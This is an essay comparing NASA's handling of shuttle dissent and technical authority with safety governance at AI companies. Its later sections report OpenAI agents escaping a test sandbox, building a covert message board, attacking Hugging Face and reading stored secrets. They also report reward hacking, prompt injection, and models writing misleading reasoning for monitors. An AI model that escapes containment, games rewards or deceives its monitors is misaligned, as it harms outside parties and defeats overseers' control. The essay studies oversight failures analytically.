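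The largest piece known to have come off an ice-frost ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds. Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds might break away, and one could be catastrophic if it came off at the worst time and place. The engineers therefore rated the risk "probable/catastrophic", meaning that the ramps would probably cause catastrophic damage over about 100 flights. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that no shuttle had ever flown with a risk that NASA formally classed as unacceptable.

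Wayne Hale, who had tried to get military pictures of Columbia, was by now the shuttle programme manager. He thought the flight should go ahead but decided he could not accept this risk on his own, so he referred it to the agency's leaders. In 1986, by contrast, Stanley Reinartz had kept the O-ring dispute at Marshall.

The Flight Readiness Review lasted two days and filled a room for about 250 people, while others listened from overflow rooms. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, attended. At the end, Bill Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, polled the board. Everyone voted to fly except the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the Chief Engineer, Chris Scolese. O'Connor had held the same job in January 2003, when he left the question of photographing Columbia to the shuttle programme.

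According to *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006), a propulsion group from three field centres also called the risk unacceptable, and a review panel had advised against flying with the ramps as they were. The tank project at Marshall supported the launch provided that NASA redesigned the ramps as soon as it could. Gerstenmaier told reporters that engineers had disagreed among themselves and that the dispute was not simply between engineers and managers.

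Each member had to sign a certificate containing the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". Harwood (2006), in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*, reports that O'Connor and Scolese crossed out these words and handwrote their own statements. Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle", but added that he would not appeal because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. O'Connor also wrote that he was no-go, but that he would not appeal against Griffin's acceptance of the risk and concurred with proceeding.

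Two days after the review, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said in a joint statement, *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, that NASA should redesign the ramps before the flight but that the crew could return safely. O'Connor told reporters that he had voted no partly to make sure the decision was made at the highest level. He did not feel strongly enough to "lie down in the flame trench", the channel under the launch pad that carries away the exhaust.

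### Griffin's reasons

Griffin explained his reasoning to reporters on 17 June, in a briefing recorded in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). The shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and they had never destroyed one, so he did not think they were likely to destroy one in the next 16 flights. He also thought the models were too pessimistic, because they predicted worse foam loss than NASA had seen.

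The first argument is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the engineers were right and there was an even chance of at least one disaster in 100 flights. The risk would then be about 0.7 percent per flight, which leaves a 45 percent chance of flying 114 times without a disaster. The flight record was therefore quite compatible with the engineers' rating. The same risk per flight gives only about a 10 percent chance of disaster in 16 flights, so the rating was also compatible with Griffin's own claim. He and the engineers were largely applying "probable" to different numbers of flights.

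His argument about the crew was better. Foam damage would not stop a shuttle from reaching orbit and would become dangerous only during re-entry, and this time the astronauts would inspect the orbiter before then. NASA also had a plan for serious damage, which it had not had for Columbia. The crew could try to repair the orbiter or wait on the station, which could support them for about 82 days. Atlantis could be ready to fetch them in roughly half that time.

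O'Connor acknowledged an obvious flaw in the rescue plan. Atlantis would have had the same ramps, and NASA would not have had time to change them, so managers would have had to launch another crew with a design that had just crippled an orbiter. O'Connor said this would have been easier to justify if engineers had already predicted that kind of damage, but the decision would still have been very hard.

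Griffin also talked openly about the schedule. The station was unfinished and the shuttle was due to retire in 2010, so he did not want caution in 2006 to force NASA to squeeze six flights into the final year. Managers in 1986 and 2003 had denied that such pressures affected them. Because Griffin named the schedule as a reason, others could judge whether it was a good one. He accepted that he was risking the programme and said he would move to shut it down if another shuttle was lost.

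Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. Its safe return is almost no evidence of who was right about the ramps, because even if the engineers' rating was correct, the ramps had a less than 1 percent chance of causing a disaster on that flight.

The way NASA reached the decision is more informative. In 1986, Thiokol's managers withdrew the engineers' objection before anyone above Marshall heard it. In 2006, the two most senior technical officials put their objections in writing, and the person with the final say heard them directly and answered them in public. Gerstenmaier and Hale could not have presented the vote as unanimous.

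But the decision also shows the limits of the reform. Griffin told reporters that his staff had a duty to say exactly what they thought, and that "all of that is advice". The Columbia board had wanted the technical authority to do more than advise. Gerstenmaier told a reporter that the flight did not need a waiver, so O'Connor and Scolese were opposing a judgement about acceptable risk, and the power to refuse waivers did not apply. NASA had planned to make the safety chief's concurrence a condition of launch, which might have given O'Connor a veto, but he concurred, so we can't know how strong it was.

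### Who can refuse what

NASA was already changing the system again, having revised its governance in 2005. In an article on the rules that followed, NASA (2013) traced both technical authority and the protection of dissent to the Columbia board. The new arrangement covered all of NASA's space flight programmes and replaced the separate system of warrants with three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine.

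All three get their power from the administrator. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer* page, engineering and safety authority now passes through the associate administrator to the Chief Engineer and the safety chief, and then to the field centre directors, who choose people to exercise it on particular projects. For programmes involving several centres, NASA set up a route that bypassed the centre directors, so that none would have to settle a dispute involving their own centre.

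The programme does not pay the people who hold technical authority. NASA's budget request for 2021, in *Safety, Security, and Mission Services*, had a separate line called "Agency Technical Authority". On an engineering project, the centre's engineering managers, not the project manager, appraise the person who holds the authority. The programme does pay most working engineers, so they cannot hold technical authority.

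What the authorities can refuse depends on who wrote the rule. The table follows NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, guidance from about 2007.

| Decision | Who decides | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiving a technical requirement set by NASA headquarters or a field centre | The technical authority, and the ruling is binding | The manager can appeal or withdraw the request |
| Waiving a requirement the programme set for itself | The programme, if no higher requirement is broken | The technical authority can file a dissent |
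| Any other programme decision | The programme manager | The technical authority can file a dissent |
| A dispute that nobody lower down can settle | The administrator | |

In the guidance's example, NASA requires a certain safety margin for a pressure tank, and a project decides to add more. The project can later remove the extra margin on its own, but it needs the technical authority's approval to go below NASA's minimum. The authority's control over the minimum is enough only if NASA's standards cover the danger, and in 1986 they did not cover cold O-rings.

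The Task Group had described warrant holders as essentially owning their standards. The later guidance avoids that word because "no one really owns a requirement". Authorities assigned to a programme or project do not write requirements, and the manager is still responsible for the mission's safety and success. This divides the powers that the board had wanted to put in one place.

### How a formal dissent works

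NASA gives its staff three choices when they are asked about a decision. They can agree, disagree but fully support it, or file what has been called a *Formal Dissent* since 2020. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's* define the older version as a disagreement important enough to need a decision from higher management. Under the governance handbook, NASA (2020), which the agency amended in 2023, the process works as follows:

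1. The dissenter asks for the disagreement to be recorded and resolved as a Formal Dissent.
2. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present the case together to the next level of management, on both the programme side and the technical side where both are involved.
4. If the dissenter is still dissatisfied, he or she can appeal one level at a time, as far as the administrator.
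5. A manager who rejects the dissent has to explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

In a seminar for NASA engineers, Leitner (2023) explained that the technical authorities are responsible for guiding dissents through the process. A centre director can ask for a faster hearing at any level.

Several of these steps address problems in the shuttle decisions. Rodney Rocha held back his strongest e-mail because he did not want to jump the chain of command, and this procedure gives people a legitimate way to take a dissent up that chain. The joint statement of facts would have made it hard for Reinartz to tell his superiors that the O-ring question was settled without also telling them what the argument had been about.

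The second step could also be an obstacle. A dissent needs a "clear and sound rationale", and the handbook rules out vague opposition, which is reasonable because managers can't investigate every bad feeling. But neither Boisjoly nor Rocha's team could say how great the danger was, and a manager could use this rule to demand proof of danger again. A better reading is that "we do not know whether this is safe, and here is why" counts as a sound rationale.

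Timing matters even more. The 2007 guidance allowed a manager to go ahead "at risk" while a dissent was still being heard, as long as the next level up knew beforehand. That is sensible for a design choice that engineers can reverse later, but a dissent about a launch is useful only if somebody rules on it before lift-off. O'Connor and Scolese had two weeks between their votes and the planned launch, whereas Thiokol's engineers had one night.

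### Starliner and Artemis II

In 2024, NASA again had to decide how to bring a crew home. Boeing's Starliner capsule had carried the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station in June, on its first crewed flight. Several thrusters failed as it approached, and helium leaked from its propulsion system. Boeing believed the capsule could bring the astronauts back safely. On 24 August, Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, announced that it would return without them, and referred to the loss of Challenger and Columbia in explaining why.

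This time, doubt about the thrusters was enough to keep the crew off Starliner, which is how the burden of proof was supposed to work. Starliner landed safely in September, but that does not show that NASA was wrong, just as Discovery's landing did not show that Griffin was right. The choice was easier than in 2003 because another spacecraft was available, a SpaceX capsule that brought Wilmore and Williams home in March 2025.

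NASA's own investigation, published in February 2026, was more critical. The agency classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's administrator, said failures of leadership and decision-making troubled him more than the faulty hardware. The good decision in August had come after a series of poor ones, including accepting thruster problems from earlier test flights that engineers had not fully explained.

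Artemis II, the first crewed flight around the Moon since 1972, raised a question closer to the one NASA faced with STS-121. During an uncrewed test flight in 2022, the Orion capsule's heat shield lost pieces of charred material that should have stayed in place. NASA concluded that gas trapped inside the shield had cracked it. In December 2024 the agency decided to fly Artemis II with the shield it had already built and to change the capsule's path through the atmosphere.

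Charles Camarda, an engineer and former astronaut who flew on STS-114, publicly opposed this, arguing that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to predict it. Isaacman met him and other outside critics in January 2026 and let them question the agency's engineers. Camarda was not persuaded, but Isaacman backed the decision. Four astronauts flew the mission in April 2026 and returned safely.

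As with STS-121, one safe return is weak evidence about the risk, because nobody had thought disaster was close to certain. The Artemis decision also looks harder to defend than the STS-121 decision in one respect. Griffin's best argument was that the shuttle crew could wait on the station if the shuttle was damaged. The Artemis crew had no station or rescue ship, so their safe return depended on NASA being right about the heat shield.

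### The 2025 protest

In July 2025, nearly 300 current and former NASA employees signed the *Voyager Declaration*, an open letter to acting administrator Sean Duffy. Deep budget cuts had been proposed, and staff were leaving. Among other things, the signatories objected to any change to technical authority made for reasons other than safety and mission assurance, and warned that NASA was turning away from the lessons of Columbia.

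Many of the letter's signatories withheld their names, which suggests that they did not trust the protections NASA had promised to dissenters. Formal Dissent was of little use to them because a dissenter has to come forward and argue the case in person. The process also ends with the administrator, whose office they were complaining to. The letter does not prove that the cuts had made any particular flight more dangerous.

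Under the arrangement NASA ended up with, technical authorities do not depend on a programme manager for their pay or appointment, so a manager under schedule pressure can't easily get rid of them. But their powers and budget still come from the top of the agency. The main weakness of the arrangement is that if the pressure starts there, they have nobody inside NASA to appeal to.

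## Do the conditions behind the shuttle decisions exist at AI labs?

Several writers on artificial intelligence have used the shuttle accidents as a warning, usually citing Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance. The security researcher Johann Rehberger did so in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes and discusses. He was writing about products built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models don't follow instructions reliably, and an attacker can slip them new instructions in a web page or an e-mail (*prompt injection*). Rehberger argued that companies let the models take consequential actions anyway, drop human checks because "it worked last time", and mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security.

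Trusting a product because nobody has attacked it yet is closer to NASA's confidence after 24 safe flights than to its treatment of burnt O-rings. The O-rings came back with damage that engineers could measure, but a product that nobody has attacked has no damage to inspect. A clean record is also weaker evidence here than it was for the shuttle, because attackers can wait for a target worth the trouble, whereas the timing of cold weather didn't depend on what was at stake.

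*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum essay, compares NASA's acceptance of O-ring erosion to the way Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treated a risk in its own model testing. According to the essay, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that it had used Claude Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software that was testing that same model. Anthropic called this a potential risk that it was "actively monitoring". Anthropic had also promised in 2023, according to the essay, to define its fourth level of safeguards before training models that needed the third. By April 2026 it had a model at the third level but had not defined the fourth.

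The missed promise is the better parallel because a company departed from its own written standard. The debugging was a single disclosed event, so it does not show a standard slipping over time. The essay adds that Anthropic's documents record safety researchers' concerns and the releases go ahead, but it names nobody who advised against a release. It also says that NASA never changed an Apollo milestone to suit the schedule, but NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon in 1968 partly because the lunar module its crew was supposed to test was late.

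In both shuttle decisions, managers had come to see warning signs as tolerable, and objectors had to prove danger. Both decisions were made under schedule pressure, and some of the dissent never reached the people in charge. Events at AI companies in 2026 are better evidence of whether these conditions exist there than the essays are.

### The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. According to its technical report, it ran the tests in a *sandbox*, an environment cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The models got out of the sandbox while working as *agents*, carrying out long tasks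 on their own.

OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble. The table combines accounts from *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) and *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a software storage tool as a message board, and reached the internet | An internal team noticed, but the work continued |
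| 27 June | Used the message board to move through the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation run |
| 5 July | Knocked out the tool that held the message board | Staff opened a security incident |
| 11 July | About 700 of some 1,200 agents attacked Hugging Face | Staff took another week to work out what was happening |
| 19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets | OpenAI recognised the problem and began its response |

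In a critical commentary, *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that the team that saw the message board in May neither stopped the work nor told anyone higher up. This resembles the early handling of the O-rings, when inspectors found erosion after the second shuttle flight and nobody raised it at the next review.

But NASA came to accept O-ring erosion over years, and its reasons can be traced through the calculations and labels it left. OpenAI's staff let the activity pass for about six weeks, and no published document gives their reasons. They may have decided that the message board was harmless, or different people may have made separate misjudgements without consulting each other. Security staff also see many alerts, and stopping work for every one would be impractical.

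OpenAI didn't understand the problem well enough to predict what would come next. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents lost their message board and then rebuilt it. They got back onto the internet through a previously unknown software flaw.

OpenAI's training may have made matters worse, much as NASA's leak check on the O-rings blew holes in the putty that shielded them. Sabin reports that one agent broke into a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for succeeding. OpenAI calls this kind of cheating, known as *reward hacking*, "a common problem". NASA had called foam loss "in-family" for similar reasons, and in both cases familiarity with the problem did not help predict how bad it could get.

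### How OpenAI treated the near miss

The break-in harmed Hugging Face, but it was also a near miss, because agents with this much access could have done far worse. OpenAI did not play it down. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was "an unprecedented incident", and the company later called it a "warning shot" to the world (Muncaster, 2026). OpenAI paused some of its work on new models, delayed the release of one called Astra, and admitted that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

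NASA did much less after foam hit a booster on STS-112, when it assigned an "action" and let the deadline slip past Columbia's launch. However, NASA could deal with that strike internally, while OpenAI's agents had run their own code on 41 of another company's servers. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The later admission about missed signals is harder to dismiss as publicity, since it gave the company's critics evidence to use against it.

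OpenAI also let outsiders investigate, which Jackson and Ford give it credit for. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had six days for well over a thousand long transcripts, or more than 50 per person per day, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI did not give them access to the unreleased model behind 95 percent of the agents, and it limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July.

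That period excluded the sighting in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also studied the agents rather than the staff, and Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's report contains nothing about its employees' reasoning. The Rogers Commission could question Mulloy and Reinartz under oath about their reasoning, but no outsider has publicly questioned the people who let the evaluation run on 27 June in this way.

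OpenAI has since built new monitors. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, when run on records of the break-in, they flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. However, catching an attack that has already happened is easier than catching a new one. The old monitoring tool had also raised an alert two weeks before the attack, so detection was only part of the problem.

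### Proof and deadlines

In March 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised a company post about its approach to safety. According to Fortune's (2025) summary, he said the post inclined OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would be the same reversal of the burden of proof that Lund described after Challenger. But Brundage was interpreting a general statement, and his criticism doesn't show how OpenAI made any particular decision.

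A dispute from the months before the break-in is better evidence. It is described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report based partly on internal e-mails. Two employees warned top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). OpenAI said that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on problems people reported.

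The warning resembles the Columbia engineers' request for photographs. In both cases, people wanted to look more closely at something they thought might be dangerous, and they had little chance of proving the danger without doing so. But closer monitoring might not have prevented the break-in, given what happened to the June alert.

OpenAI executives reportedly answered a safety warning by citing the release date, which is also more direct evidence of schedule pressure than most of the shuttle record contains. Investigators of the shuttle accidents mostly had to infer that deadlines affected the managers' judgement. Mulloy's remark about launching "next April" comes close to direct evidence, but he said he was objecting to a new temperature rule.

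Marcus blames greed and compares the case to the Ford Pinto, a car notorious for fuel-tank fires. This is the misconduct explanation again, and it doesn't easily account for OpenAI's later decision to delay Astra. A company that cared only about release dates probably would not have done that. NASA likewise grounded the fleet in 2002, despite the Node 2 deadline, once managers believed the danger was real. In both organisations, the schedule seems to have mattered most while the danger was still in doubt.

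Similar pressures probably exist at AI labs. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. Those disclosures do not establish that anyone at either company ignored a warning.

### Who hears the dissent

The two OpenAI employees reached senior executives, so their case is more like August 1985, when NASA headquarters heard about O-ring erosion and kept flying the shuttle, than the night of the Thiokol teleconference. The sighting in May is closer to the teleconference, because the news seems to have stayed with the team that had it. Members of Congress also heard late. According to Constantin, OpenAI's reply to a congressman's questions on 31 August did not mention the employees' warnings.

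By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety or had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

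OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed one model's training to improve security. Mills's sources are anonymous, and she doesn't say how many of their colleagues disagree. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter.

The companies' leaders say many of the same things in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads its work on making models behave as intended, quoted his chief executive as writing that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". In 1986, by contrast, NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. Mistaken confidence is probably the main explanation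 for the shuttle decisions, but it explains much less about the decisions of people who call their own work dangerous. They can still misjudge a particular alert, as OpenAI's on-call staff did, and they may believe that it would achieve nothing if only their company stopped.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press report on ABC News, 2026). OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not give details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

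The three replied in an open letter. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a different explanation for each case:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter says he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing. In a separate post on X, which Forlini quotes, he said the company had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job.
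- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' written reasoning open to inspection. He said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's e-mail for recruiting. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

Constantin reports another allegation that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. A company with secrets to protect has reason to worry about messages it can't check later. But many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, and the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. The public evidence doesn't show which side is right.

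It also doesn't show that OpenAI had overruled the three on a particular decision, so the case is less like the Thiokol teleconference than Thiokol's reassignment of McDonald and Boisjoly after they testified. Whatever Thiokol intended, their colleagues could have concluded that speaking up was risky. Korbak and colleagues say the same has happened at OpenAI, where staff who once disagreed openly are now afraid to speak.

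They have an interest in saying so, but their letter also describes a company where dissent had been fairly easy. It mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about slowing the pace of development. Staff were still talking to Mills seven weeks after the dismissals became public. Either they weren't very frightened or they trusted outsiders more than the official route, like the NASA employees who signed the *Voyager Declaration* anonymously.

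### Where the comparison breaks down

NASA had a written rule that the external tank must not shed debris, and falling foam clearly broke it. AI companies have fewer settled rules. The Apollo essay found no protocol at any company or regulator for when a model may help to test itself. Someone who objects to the practice has no requirement to cite, and a manager needs no waiver to continue, so the objection is easier to overrule. In 1986, the lack of a temperature limit for the O-rings likewise made the engineers' objection easier to overrule. But a rule alone isn't enough. OpenAI's agents were clearly not supposed to reach the internet, and the evaluation continued after they did.

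A shuttle launch also forced a decision, and Thiokol had a veto because NASA would not fly until Kilminster said yes. An AI company trains a model, tests it, uses it internally and releases it in stages, and harm can begin at any of these points. The main model in the break-in was never meant for the public, and OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have caught what the agents were doing. A formal go or no-go vote before release would therefore have come too late. When someone objects to work already under way, managers can overrule them by letting it continue. However, objectors have longer to make their case. Thiokol's engineers had one evening, while OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting and the attack.

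NASA's managers knew the crews by name, while the victims of an AI failure may be strangers who do not know that anyone is running a test. That makes a warning easier to set aside, though the injured party may be able to push back after the failure. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, the head of Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and for full details of the attack. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. The prospect of such demands should make the next warning harder to ignore.

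Competition is probably the most important difference. Thiokol had one customer to please, and no rival was about to launch a shuttle. A manager at an AI company can argue that delaying a release would lose money and protect nobody, because a competitor would release something similar. This gives even a manager who accepts the warning a reason to go ahead. But competitors also give dissenters somewhere else to work. Korbak had come to OpenAI from Anthropic, whereas Boisjoly said the aerospace industry had blackballed him.

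Nobody could stop Challenger's launch once its boosters had ignited, but a company can switch off a model, as OpenAI did with the one behind most of the attack. If a pause causes little disruption and can be reversed, managers have less reason to refuse an objector who asks for one. But they may also take a risk because they expect to be able to undo it, which requires noticing the problem in time. By the time OpenAI noticed, its agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

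Finally, an O-ring behaves the same way whether or not engineers are watching it, but Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, a good test result is less reassuring than a successful booster firing was. That is a reason to wait if the company has to show that a model is safe, but if objectors have to show that it is dangerous, they may have even less evidence than Boisjoly did.

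## How does the authority of AI lab safety staff compare with what the Columbia board asked for?

It matters a lot which decisions safety staff at an AI company control when they cannot prove that a model is dangerous. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA, in recommendation R7.5-1, to give eight duties to an authority outside the shuttle programme. The nearest equivalents at AI companies are in their *safety frameworks*, documents that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do before it trains or releases such a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written one.

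### Two signatures at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026), the company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and the riskiest ones it uses internally. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the report and criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead.

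The officer's duties also include approving relevant development and release decisions, which looks like a veto. But Anthropic does not specify in the policy what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who can appoint and dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can do both, the officer may not be able to maintain a veto in a serious disagreement. At Thiokol, Robert Lund dropped his recommendation against launching after his superior asked him to think like a manager.

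Dissent travels further under this policy than it did at NASA. Once the chief executive and the officer have approved a report, they send it, along with the internal criticism, to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors. William Lucas, by contrast, saw Thiokol's fax on the morning of the Challenger launch with nothing attached to show that the engineers still disagreed. At least 200 Anthropic employees also receive the full report. Staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and they don't have to go to the officer to do it.

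The directors and trustees usually hear about a decision after it has been made. They have to approve it only when a major part of the case for going ahead is the "marginal risk" argument that other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway. Sending that argument upwards makes sense, because it is the one commercial pressure is most likely to distort. But someone lower down must first decide that it plays a major part. Mulloy made a similar judgement in 1986 when he decided that the O-rings were a Level III issue, so Aldrich never heard about them.

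### OpenAI's advisers and its proposed vetoes

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The group is therefore advisory, as NASA's safety office was after Challenger.

OpenAI began to change this after its agents broke into Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. OpenAI also started to rewrite the framework because it had concluded that the original was obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

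OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines published in September, calls for structured safety documents before any such frontier run continues. Ideally, each would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. This would put the burden of proof back on the people who want to proceed.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese news report, describes the process. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice president, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Boisjoly's 1985 memos were filed without an answer, so the duty to respond may be as useful as the veto.

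These powers are not yet settled. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the guidelines say that each reviewer *should* have a veto, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice. The newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* describes a 2026 reorganisation that placed the safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. On that chart, the head of safety could be overruling their own boss by vetoing a run, a position similar to Wiley Bunn's at Marshall.

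The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

One of the August changes doesn't require anyone to use a veto. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, the activity that triggered it stops. On 27 June, on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. Under the new rule, they would have needed grounds for calling the alert false. The September guidelines may be weaker. As the Chinese reports describe them, training pauses if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The staff on duty in June did respond to their alert, so a similar rule might not have stopped the evaluation.

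### The duties side by side

Google DeepMind's arrangements are harder to compare. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, the fourth version since May 2024 according to the company's own list. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall. But it called the new governance section "thin" and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. If that is right, Google DeepMind's own management holds most of the duties on the Columbia board's list. The table covers the other two companies.

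| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them | The company, which is rewriting its framework |
| Grant exceptions | The officer rules on how the policy applies | Leadership can reject the safeguards its advisers recommend |
| Analyse risks and how they combine | Internal experts, in the Risk Reports | Internal teams; safety cases proposed |
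| Decide what counts as a problem | The chief executive and the officer, when they approve the assessment | The company, from its own tests and expert assessments |
| Verify readiness | The same two people; outside review in limited cases | The Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards |
| Make the final decision | The same two people; sometimes the board and trustees | Leadership, with oversight by a board committee |
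| Pay and dismiss safety staff | Not stated in the policy | Safety teams sit within research |

The board's reform also depended on the items in the last two rows, which are not among its eight duties. One of the eight, approving the terms for recertifying an ageing shuttle, has no obvious counterpart at an AI company.

In both companies, the people responsible for the release schedule also make the final decisions on safety. The Columbia board objected to the same arrangement in the shuttle programme. The main exception is Anthropic's rule that its own board must approve changes to the policy.

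Companies don't always classify results in their own favour. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's highest level of hacking ability. It had come to that view only the night before. OpenAI confirmed the rating, which requires stronger safeguards, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. NASA's control board did the opposite in 2002, when it declined to call the foam loss on STS-112 an anomaly. However, OpenAI made its choice weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when the danger was fresh, and NASA was also strict about safety in the period after each accident.

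### Rewriting a rule instead of waiving it

Under R7.5-1, the shuttle programme would have needed an outside body's permission to break a rule. An AI company can change the rule instead. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

Three of these revisions changed the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. The threshold for AI that can automate research changed in April and again in July. In July, Anthropic decided that a model would not cross it if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors kept overall progress steady. The company explained that the threshold was meant to capture a dramatic acceleration and had "proven difficult to operationalize". This is believable, since Anthropic (2026) had already admitted in its February policy notes that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required more subjective judgement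 than it would like. But an engineer who thought in June that a model had crossed the threshold might find in July that the threshold had changed.

Anthropic has also changed rules after failing to meet them. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, and the company argued that the shorter interval made teams rush. The more important case is its 2023 promise to define the next level of safeguards before reaching the current one, which the essay on Apollo used as evidence of slipping standards. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic withdrew that promise in March 2025 because it thought the approach added needless complexity, so the promise no longer applied in 2026.

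The largest change came in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The new version sets out what developers across the industry should do, including making "a strong argument" that their models will not contribute to a catastrophe. The shuttle program normally applied the same burden of proof. But Anthropic no longer promises to meet this standard regardless of what its competitors do. It still commits unconditionally to publishing its reasoning, and says it would strongly consider pausing even where the policy does not require it.

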